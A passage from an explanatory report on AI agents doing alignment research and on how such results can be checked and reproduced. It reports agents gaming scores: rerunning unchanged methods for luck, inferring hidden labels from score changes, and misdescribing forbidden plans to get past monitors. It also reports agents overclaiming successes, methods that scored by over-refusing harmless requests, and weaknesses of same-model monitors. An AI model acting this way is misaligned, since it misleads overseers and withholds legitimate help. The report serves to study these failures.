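| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | no ideas submitted |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | no ideas submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | no ideas submitted |
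| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | 12% |

A model vulnerable to prompt injection follows instructions hidden in a document or web page it is processing. Reward hacking here means the target model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants.

### Why the score is a geometric mean

For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. To combine the closed fractions $c_1, \dots, c_k$ from $k$ benchmarks, Chen and colleagues use the geometric mean:

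$$\text{score} = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_k)^{1/k}$$

A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% has a lower ordinary average, 50%, but a higher geometric mean, about 43%. When the score is the geometric mean, an agent therefore gains little by perfecting the easy benchmarks and neglecting the hard one.

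This also explains some of the low scores in the table. The winning method against sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback and 33% on one about personal disputes. Its overall score of 26% implies that it closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third benchmark.

Scoring agents on several benchmarks turned out to be essential. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single prompt injection test, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on one unseen test, and it widened the gap by 12% on another. They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams that each worked on a different benchmark. All three teams raised their own scores, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on unseen tests. Some of the rejected methods had scored well by making the model refuse harmless requests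 too.

### Held-out tests, audits and larger models

For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is stronger evidence for some failures than for others, because some held-out tests were closer to what the agents were optimising. The prompt injection test put the model in a new setting where it used tools, while the power-seeking test used unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising.

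Chen and colleagues also chose held-out tests that involve the same underlying cause as the original ones. They consider lying under pressure and lying because someone told the model to as different problems, so a good result on the first is weak evidence about the second.

The methods kept their benefit when the researchers used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from a different family, which makes it less likely that the method relies on a quirk of one model. But the largest model had 14 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model probably has.

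Results were more mixed on Petri, the tool that stages adversarial conversations and rates the worst behaviour in each from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, but by very different amounts. The rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the possible improvement. The rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or about 28%, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

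The audit also raises doubts about the value of a long search. On deception, the winning method did no better under Petri than one from the middle of the agents' ranking, and on prompt injection it did only slightly better. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure and treat the pattern as an open question. The agents may have reached the limit of what such small models can learn in 30 minutes of training, or the benchmarks may stop tracking real improvement above a certain score.

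### What the fixes cost

A method failed the check on general ability only if the trained model's likely range of scores on a test was entirely below the untrained model's. The three tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions, with 200 or 300 questions each. With so few questions, a method could lower a score by as much as roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass.

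The instruction-following score fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of the failures. Each drop alone could be due to chance, but the probability of ten drops out of ten by chance is about 1 in 1,000. The method against reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Anthropic nevertheless says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues are more careful in their appendix, saying the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

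A fix for one failure might also make another worse. To check for this, Chen and colleagues had Petri score ten kinds of harm together in two searches, each lasting a week. One search used a model with 32 billion weights and the other a model with 72 billion, with twelve agents working on each. The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger, and serious trade-offs between the ten harms were rare. Because the agents were now optimising the Petri score, the audit was no longer an independent test.

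However, making the models safer also made them less willing to help. The safest version of the smaller model scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections for that model.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Participants had up to eight hours for each idea and described the training method and data in writing. The research team then implemented each idea and ran it three times.

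On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents worked as a team, so this can represent up to 32 hours of agent work. Chen and colleagues put the price of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, which covers the use of the language model but not the graphics processors.

Unlike the participants, the agents could see a score and revise their ideas. Their result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck makes it look better than it is. For both reasons, Chen and colleagues say they do not regard the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at the leading companies may have more time, resources and incentive to produce strong ideas.

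The geometric mean probably further disadvantaged the human ideas. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the whole score is zero, and someone with only one attempt can't find out which benchmark it was. One participant foresaw this, writing that "a too-small update scores zero just like a broken one". On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

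The best human and agent ideas about deception both involve collecting the model's answers to neutral questions and training it to give the same answers under pressure. The agent's version adds pairs of passages that differ only in whether one statement is true or false. The model learns to correct the false version and continue the true one, so it cannot succeed by contradicting everything. The human version instead focuses the training on questions where the model has already given in. Because the starting ideas are so similar, much of the difference in score may come from the agents' chance to make adjustments.

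However, on the reward hacking problem, the agents' first idea already scored above zero, while all five human ideas scored zero. A fairer test would give people the same number of scored attempts as the agents, or compare the human ideas with only the agents' first ones.

The size of the agents' lead also depends on which figures are compared. On deception, Anthropic contrasts 85% for the agents with 20% for the researchers. The agents' figure averages the best results of several searches, while the researchers' figure averages all the human ideas. The best single results are much closer, at 82% for the agents and 68% for the researchers.

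### A Claude model trains its successor

The last part of the study tested whether a model could align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. However, the two models were close in ability, with scores of 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

Sonnet could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The researchers rejected any solution that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more likely to notice it was being tested. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

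This is an impressive result for so little data, but the two percentages are not a fair comparison. Sonnet had been optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%, and that figure is the best of many attempts. Anthropic's training has to address many problems beyond the audit's ten. Chen and colleagues warn that the finding does not apply to alignment as a whole, and they did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

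Anthropic calls the solution "roughly 15,000 times more efficient than our production alignment procedure". If this refers to the number of examples, the production procedure would use at least 30 million. The version of the paper with the more modest title omits this claim and instead compares the 2,400 examples with published training sets for open-weight models, which are roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger.

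This result doesn't contradict the failure on Sonnet 4, because the tasks were different. In the first experiment, researchers took a method that agents had developed on small models and applied it to a large one. Here the agent searched on the large model from the start, so its method didn't have to transfer between models. For a developer, this suggests running the search on the model that needs fixing, although each attempt then costs more.

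### Two titles and no outside replication

The study has appeared under two titles. One title says that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate alignment failures", and the other says that they can "mitigate well-characterized alignment failures". The main results are the same in both versions, and it is unclear which came first.

The second title is more accurate, because every failure in the study already had benchmarks. One abstract says the methods work "while preserving general capability", and the other says "while largely preserving" it. Even "largely" is generous, given what happened to instruction-following. The more modest version's abstract also says that the human researchers submitted "one-shot" methods. Chen and colleagues' web version has the bolder title but the weaker claim about capability.

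The two versions also reply differently to Bowkis and colleagues, who consider automated research dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors through. The bolder version says that here "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The other version refers only to benchmarks and evaluations fixed in advance. That claim is easier to defend, because fallible people chose the benchmarks and a language model graded many of the answers.

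Both teams released their code, but no independent group seems to have published a replication of either experiment as of early October 2026. The evidence that the agents' methods work comes almost entirely from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, which also built the agents, chose the tests and supplied the human comparisons.

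## How can a single result be verified?

Without an outside replication, readers have to judge Anthropic's two experiments by the researchers' own checks. Checks vary greatly in strength. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, but a language model rating its own paper may score it highly because the style is familiar.

### From formal proof to a model's own opinion

Ding and colleagues rank checks by soundness, meaning whether a claim that passes must be true, and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. Their ranking has eight levels. Five kinds of check matter most here:

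| Kind of check | What a pass shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the premises | The formal statement may differ from the claim in words |
| Executed test | The program or model did what it should on the inputs tested | Other inputs may give other results |
| Fresh held-out data | The result carries over to examples that nobody used to develop it | The new data may share a quirk with the old |
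| Independent expert review | A qualified reader found no fatal mistake | Experts are slow, disagree with each other and can miss things |
| A model's own opinion | The model rated the work highly | Models favour long answers and their own output |

Ding and colleagues rank executed tests and held-out data equally. Below these they place physical experiments and simulations, then checks that cited sources support a claim, then learned graders (models trained to score answers), with expert review lower still. Ranking learned graders above experts is debatable. Ding and colleagues themselves warn that an agent can game such a grader and that its accuracy can drop without warning on unfamiliar material, which an expert may at least recognize as unfamiliar.

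The ranking applies to individual claims, so one project can receive several grades. When an agent schedules telescope observations, the resulting data show whether it chose well, but there is no comparable check on its explanation of those data. Ding and colleagues warn that readers tend to trust all of a project's claims as much as the best-checked one. Of the nine systems in their survey that ran a closed research loop, only CAMEO had its loop validated by physical experiments. CAMEO searched for new materials and predates language-model agents.

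### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians have the strongest check available. They can write proofs in Lean, a programming language made for this, and a small program at Lean's core accepts or rejects each step, regardless of how confident the accompanying prose sounds.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Somebody has to check the others by reading and following the written argument.

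Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than 24 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A wrong sign is easy to overlook in a long argument, but a Lean proof that depended on it would fail.

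Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. According to Infobae, he also expects possibly serious errors in some of the proofs, and worries most about the proofs without a Lean version.

Lean can check that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person has to check that this statement means the same as the one in the paper. The written proof and the Lean proof can also differ. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the two proofs did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models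 may have produced two different proofs. Even so, anyone who trusted the written proof because of the Lean proof was relying on an argument that no computer had checked.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. Scientific American reported that mathematicians found the key step in one result from OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. They had to know the literature to notice this.

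Expert review is harder when hundreds of papers arrive at once. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Another mathematician could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. A proof that experts can't follow may still be right, but their failure to find a mistake in it is weak evidence that it is correct.

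A developer's own confidence is also weak evidence. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI believed at least five attempts were likely correct. One attempt that OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

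### Which checks alignment research can use

Lean can't verify the claim "this training makes the model more honest", because honesty has no agreed formal definition. A formal proof could at most cover a narrower claim, such as that a scoring program calculates what it should. Alignment researchers therefore rely mainly on tests, held-out data and judgement.

Chen and colleagues' evidence for their agents' methods comes from several levels of the ranking. Some of their benchmarks score the target model's answers with a fixed rule, which makes them executed tests. Others use a language model to grade free text or whole conversations. In the Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted the conversations and graded them. Petri was the only test in the main experiments that nobody had used to select a method, but its scores were a model's opinion. Applying a strict rule to fresh data would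 give better evidence than Petri or the benchmarks used for selection, although it is hard to write a rule that detects deception in an open conversation.

People also had to decide whether each benchmark measured the right thing. Before accepting one, the researchers read about 25 test examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were correct and that a bad response showed the behaviour in question rather than confusion about the task. Many benchmarks would benefit from this kind of expert review, but the sample is small. If all 25 labels in a random sample are correct, the error rate in the whole benchmark could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

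Experts also need to see the right part of the work. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which people supervised a coding agent but saw only its program's output. The agent never completed a full task, because many different bugs could have caused the same wrong output. When the feedback also drew on the code, the agent could make progress again. An alignment researcher who sees only a table of scores has a similar problem, because different errors could produce the same scores.

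### Shortcuts in the data

A score can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Reward hacking* means raising a score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose, and the agents in the weak-teacher experiment found several ways to do this. Wen and colleagues describe agents that got good scores without learning anything from the weak teacher.

On the mathematics data, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so they could judge solutions well by counting answers. The coding solutions came from several language models, and the agents learned to group them by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also wrote tests for the code and ran them. Running code is an excellent way to judge it, but a developer who needs to supervise a superhuman system can't count on having such a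 test.

A held-out test may not reveal that a method relies on a shortcut. Wen and colleagues set aside harder or differently sourced problems for each task, but methods that relied on shortcuts did well on these too, presumably because the problems contained the same patterns. They therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets, as they did when they applied two methods developed on the chat data to mathematics and code.

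The agents can also exploit feedback from the scoring system. Because they could submit predictions without limit, some changed individual predictions and inferred the correct labels from the change in score. Others trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the model that scored best by chance, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.

Wen and colleagues had not anticipated any of these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully but relied on the same tricks.

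### The best of 150 noisy scores

A researcher can also get an inflated score without shortcuts or cheating, by trying many methods and reporting the best. Suppose 150 methods would each average 50% over many runs. If each is run once and chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 2 points, about two-thirds of them will fall between 48% and 52%, but the highest will be about 55%.

If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the expected excess is

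$$\text{excess of the best score} = \sigma \times m_n$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $m_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. For 10 draws, $m_n$ is about 1.54, for 150 it is about 2.65, and for 1,000 it is about 3.24. With 2 points of noise, the best score is therefore too high by about 3.1, 5.3 or 6.5 points. Most of the damage comes from the first few dozen attempts.

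A fresh test removes the excess because the winner's luck on the old test does not carry over. Its expected score on the new test is 50%, the same as every other method's. The researcher has to pick the winner before looking at the new scores. If the researcher runs the top 20 methods on the fresh test and reports the highest score, that score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Averaging several runs of each method also helps. With four runs per method, the noise falls from 2 points to 1 and the excess halves.

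Real methods differ in quality, which makes the problem smaller. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score among 150 methods will be about 12 points above the average, but only about 2.4 of those points will be luck.

Each best score Chen and colleagues report is the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so it is biased in this way. A few points of luck could not explain a method that closes 82% of the gap on deception, but they could easily determine which of several methods with similar scores ranks first. This may be one reason the top-ranked methods did not always stand out in the Petri audits.

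A proof that passes Lean is no less valid if OpenAI's model failed on thousands of other problems. Sutherland wants the company to publish those failures too, which would help people judge how capable the model is. The failures matter more for proofs without a Lean version, because when someone keeps only the proofs that look right from thousands of attempts, some of them will have mistakes that are hard to see.

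### Cheating, and how the researchers tried to prevent it

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues searched for the kinds of reward hacking they considered cheating. A monitor read the full record of work on each of the 1,601 methods, including the agent's written reasoning, and rated how suspicious it was from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or more meant a clear attempt to cheat, even if it failed. The researchers then had another model review each suspicious record in full.

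They confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by luck. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it misdescribed a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one case ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None became the method that the researchers reported.

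Resubmitting an unchanged method and keeping the best score inflates the result through luck, just as choosing the best of many methods does. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, keeping the best of ten scores adds about 3 points on average.

The researchers also required each agent to write its short paper about a method before training the model, including its reasons for expecting the method to work. The system froze this text before anyone saw a result and published it unchanged with the score. Medical researchers register trials in advance for a similar reason, so that nobody can invent a hypothesis afterwards to fit the data. Freezing the text does not correct for selection, however, because if an agent writes 150 honest papers, the best of the 150 scores will still overstate how well its method works.

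A monitor then compared the paper with the code. It rejected a method if the code differed materially from the paper's description, or if the paper left out a detail that another researcher would need. Another monitor checked the code for forbidden training data. Their approval covered only the version of the code they had reviewed, so any edit required a new review. The scoring program would not score a method without approval. Comparing the paper with the code addresses the mismatch between the two that Lee and colleagues found in most of their agents' submissions.

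Chen and colleagues also kept the test data away from the agents. In the weak-teacher experiment, agents could infer the labels because they submitted predictions for individual examples. Here they submitted a trained model, and a separate program ran the tests under its own user account and returned only overall scores. The unseen benchmark was still necessary because an agent could learn from those scores which kinds of method did well, and so gradually fit the benchmarks it was trying to improve on.

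### When the monitor is the same model

The agents and the monitors that approved their code were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8. In the later search for cheating, Claude Sonnet 5 rated records for suspicion, and Opus 4.8 reviewed only the records that Sonnet had flagged. The figure of 39 therefore counts only the cheating attempts that Claude models recognised.

A copy of the same model can still find real faults. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a subagent and outside AI tools raised many of the issues that the human graders later raised. A monitor also has a narrower job than the agent and isn't checking its own result.

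Using the same model as both agent and monitor is riskier when a mistake comes from a gap in the model's knowledge. Suppose a public dataset contains questions copied from a benchmark, but Claude Opus 4.8 has no information about the copying. The agent may train on the dataset without detecting the problem, and the monitor will approve the code for the same reason. Both may also apply the same wrong standard for what counts as imitating a benchmark or as a material difference between paper and code. In such cases, the monitor's approval is little evidence that the work is sound, because it would have approved the work either way.

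Ding and colleagues also point out that language models tend to prefer their own output, and that an agent that keeps revising its work to satisfy one reviewer may learn what that reviewer likes instead of how to be correct. They add that the text under review can contain instructions that manipulate an automated reviewer. When a system of several agents fails, its records may be of limited help in finding the cause. In tests they cite, even leading models correctly identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time.

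A monitor from another developer would probably miss somewhat different cases, although models trained on much the same text may miss many of the same ones. People could better measure what the monitors miss by reading a random sample of the records that passed. If they read 100 of the 1,562 and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that the rate among those records was below 3%. That would still allow for about 46 missed cases, more than the monitors found. The researchers could also plant known examples of cheating and count how many the monitor flags.

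Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the results don't show how well the safeguards would work against deliberate sabotage.

### What blind peer review can establish

Developers of research agents sometimes submit the agents' papers to scientific meetings, where reviewers do not know who wrote them. Acceptance seems like strong evidence for a paper's result, because experts judged the paper by the same standard as other submissions.

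The best-known example is AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the developers sent three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and they usually have a lower standard. Three attempts are also too few to estimate the system's acceptance rate precisely, since one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%.

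Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference in 2025, which has a higher standard for acceptance. People helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped reply to the reviewers, so the acceptance does not show what Zochi could have done alone.

Peer review is also inconsistent when people write the papers. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that repeating the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent, because if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they agree on only half of those, each accepts about 12 that the other rejects, which makes roughly 25 disagreements.

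This inconsistency matters more when papers are easy to produce. Suppose each paper from a weak system has a 10% chance of acceptance. A developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can announce the success without mentioning the rejections. The same selection effect inflates the best of 150 scores, but here outsiders may not know how many attempts were made. AI Scientist-v2's developers did disclose all three of their submissions.

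Reviewers have limited time, and conferences often assign them papers outside their speciality. NeurIPS asks them to examine the main arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues are much better informed, but each review takes an expert days.

Peer reviewers are useful for judging whether a question is worth asking, whether a comparison is fair and whether the conclusion follows from the reported results. They have difficulty telling whether those results are real, because the paper doesn't show where they contradict the recorded evidence, as in the cases Lee and colleagues found.

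## Can other researchers reproduce the work?

A reader who doubts a paper's numbers can rerun the experiment. *Reproduction* means rerunning the original code on the original data. *Replication* means testing the same claim with new code, data or models.

The label-correcting result from the weak-teacher experiment may be reproducible even though an attempt to replicate it failed. Wen and colleagues released their code, their datasets and the earlier methods they compared theirs with, and anyone can download both Qwen models. Someone else could therefore try to reproduce the result by training the same student on the same chat data and checking whether the PGR again comes out near 0.78. The researchers' unsuccessful test on Claude Sonnet 4 was an attempt at replication, since it used different data.

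Rerunning the code repeats any bug in it. Rewriting the program from the paper's description is more likely to reveal the bug, but takes much longer.

The experiment also supports the claim that the agents can find good methods. Retraining the student does not test that claim. To test it, researchers would have to repeat the whole search, preferably several times, because a single success may be luck.

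### What developers of research agents release

Other researchers can try to reproduce the work only if its developers publish enough. Ding and colleagues audited how much developers publish. They searched online archives for work on research agents from 2023 to June 2026, added a few older systems by hand for comparison, and had 125 papers after removing duplicates. Of these, 35 fitted their definition. They coded 26 in detail, 24 of which describe a system that someone could run.

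One person read each paper in full, and any released code, and recorded seven things: which stages the system covers, how autonomous it is, how the developers evaluated it, what they released, where people stepped in, how the developers checked novelty, and whether they explained how they chose which results to report.

| What the developers disclosed | Systems (of 24) |
|---|---|
| At least one point where people stepped in | 21 (88%) |
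| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 (38%) |

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its "random" choices, so running the same software with the same seed should reproduce them. An execution trace is a log of what the system did and the results it got. Without either, a reader may have a plausible program but no way to tell whether it produced the number in the paper. An agent could have copied the number from somewhere or made it up, and the code would look the same.

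Ding and colleagues are cautious about some of these rates. A second person regraded ten systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first grader 90% of the time on released materials, but only 60% on novelty checks and the selection of results. Abstracts rarely mention such things, so this was a harsh test. The figures for code and seeds are still more reliable than the one for novelty. With only 24 systems, reclassifying one changes a rate by about four percentage points.

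Ding and colleagues also did not try to run the released code, so the share of systems that other researchers could get working may be well below 83%.

### Why agent-run research is harder to repeat

A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones. One different word early on can lead an agent to a different search query, then a different method and, after five days, a different paper. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) recommends fixing the random seeds where possible, and otherwise repeating the run and reporting how much the results vary. Repeating a long search is expensive, and five repeats of the weak-teacher search would cost about $90,000 at the original price.

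The model may also change or disappear. Mo points out that companies can alter a model behind an online service without telling its users. Outsiders can keep their own copies of the Qwen models, but they can use Claude Opus 4.6 only for as long as Anthropic offers it. After that, they could still check the methods the agents found, but not how good the agents were at finding them.

Papers often leave out small details of the set-up that can greatly change the results. Ding and colleagues cite a finding that the formatting of a prompt alone can shift a model's score by as much as 76 points. The choice of agent program, the software around the model, can also nearly halve a score, so a paper that names only the model leaves out an important detail. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 39 tasks in one agent program and 51%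 of the same tasks in another.

Work by an agent with web access is also harder to reproduce because the pages it read may have changed since. The original results may now be online too. An agent that repeats the weak-teacher search today could find the winning methods on Anthropic's website, and a newer model may have learned about them in training. Its success would then be little evidence that agents can discover such methods themselves.

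Other researchers also need to know how much it would cost to repeat the work. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of well-known papers on agent benchmarks in which almost none disclosed the cost of running the models. Leaving out costs also makes it harder to compare systems fairly, because an agent may beat an older system only by making ten times as many attempts.

### What logs of failed attempts add

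Agents' work should be easier to check than people's in one respect. Researchers usually publish the method that worked and leave out the promising ideas that didn't. Wen and colleagues point out that agents record every negative result and dead end by default. Other researchers can search these logs to avoid repeating failed experiments, and developers can use them to train later agents.

The logs also help readers judge the successes, because they record how many methods the agents tried. Mo describes a study in which Luo and colleagues examined two open-source systems that write whole papers and found four faults: choosing favourable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics and selecting results after the fact. All four are easy to miss in a finished paper, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them.

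But "by default" is optimistic, since nearly all the projects in Lee and colleagues' study had inadequate files or records. Keeping good logs takes some planning. In the weak-teacher experiment, the important logs were stored outside the agents' workspace so that no agent could delete them by accident.

Somebody also has to read the logs, and an agent that works for days produces more text than a person can read. Nadgir and colleagues used language models to flag suspicious passages and then inspected the flagged runs by hand. Mo adds that an agent's explanation of a decision may not reflect how the agent reached it. The commands, outputs and files in a log are therefore better evidence than the agent's commentary.

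### Can agents do the checking?

If agents could reliably rerun other people's experiments, many more results would be checked. Agents are already very good at the easiest version of this work. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives a paper's code, data and basic instructions, and must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The papers come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Nadgir and colleagues report that the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, solved all 39 tasks in the current version, and several other agents missed only one.

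CORE-Bench uses only papers whose code was known to run, so it doesn't test how agents cope with a broken or incomplete release. Its earlier version also had flaws that nobody noticed until agents became good enough to run into them. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file that came with the code.

They also tested whether agents help people with this work, in a small randomised experiment on 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences. People with an agent took less than half as long as people without one. The difference is probably larger than measured, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent were still unfinished at the three-hour limit.

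Agents do much worse when part of the release is missing. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, they chose in advance one number that supports the central claim, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The agent had to obtain that number, within a stated tolerance, from an experiment it ran itself.

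| What the paper's authors released | What the agent had to do | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the test | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| No code, but the data are public | Write the code from the paper | 15% |

The first row is close to pure reproduction. The last row is a modest kind of replication, with new code but the same data. PaperBench, an older benchmark, covers only this harder kind. Agents rebuild 20 papers from a 2024 conference without seeing the authors' code, and a language model grades their work against detailed criteria that the authors helped write.

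In RECLAIM, the most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to write a whole method without comparing any part of it with the numbers in the paper. Agents that rebuilt a method successfully usually checked the new part against a published figure before using much computing time on it. Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their computing budget, so lack of resources was rarely the problem.

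The agents' own verdicts were unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, but the grader, Claude Sonnet 5, confirmed 73. The grader worked from logs and saved outputs and gave no credit for numbers the agents had copied from the paper. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the grader's scores, and mostly agreed with it about which runs had succeeded.

These success rates probably understate what the strongest agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. The best agent overall ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper open-weight model. But some of the agents may have seen the released code during training, which would inflate the rates in the first two rows.

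A failed attempt is also hard to interpret. In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. The cause could be an error by the agent, random variation, different hardware or a mistake in the original paper. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell which, because no person repeated the same experiments. An agent's failure is therefore only a reason to look more closely at a paper, though its success is useful evidence for it. Each run costs about $12, so researchers can afford a second and third attempt.

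Another benchmark, *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), gave six research systems summaries of eight prize-winning papers and had them write their own manuscripts. Automated reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 manuscripts that were long enough to review. Human experts then reviewed those ten, and 59% of their reviews reported made-up or unsupported claims. Nobody reran the experiments, so despite its name, the benchmark tests whether a manuscript convinces reviewers. The systems ran on older models, such as GPT-4o.

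Outside machine learning, *PRBench* (2026) asked agents to reproduce computational results from 30 physics papers. The best agent scored 34%, and none completed a reproduction from start to finish.

The largest attempt so far took place outside any benchmark. In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructed each agent to list a paper's claims, test them one at a time, keep a log as it worked and publish the files. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266, or 12%, were fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was contradicted or in dispute.

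Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Some of the conflicts may have arisen because agents tested claims at a much smaller scale than the original work, a limitation Abid also mentions. A single agent's verdict, positive or negative, therefore doesn't settle whether a paper is right.

Few of these attempts concern alignment. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena attempted to reproduce a paper about detecting deception from a model's internal workings, but the experiment consisted of giving five mathematics problems to a different model. JIghomena claimed only small-scale results and no verified ones. A proper attempt would have needed access to a model's internals and a way to train it to deceive, which is far more work than running a finished program.

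### What an agent-run alignment study should release

Suppose agents have developed a way to train a model not to deceive. An outside researcher could check the work in four steps, each of which needs different materials. With little money, the researcher could start by rescoring the answers the model gave in the original tests. With more time, they could test the trained model on new questions, then repeat the training, and finally rerun the agents' search for the method.

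Some of these materials, such as a collection of successful jailbreaks or a model trained to deceive, could help someone do harm if published. The developer could instead give them to an outside team it trusts and tell everyone else what it has held back.

Mo and Ding and colleagues both propose lists of what researchers should disclose. Combined with the lessons from RECLAIM and adapted to this example, they suggest the following:

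- The exact claim, including the test, the metric and how close a rerun must come to count as a success. The researchers should fix this before they see any results, as Chen and colleagues' agents did with their short papers.
- The code that produced the reported numbers, with the versions of all supporting software and the type of hardware.
- The training data, the exact version of the target model, and its weights before and after training.
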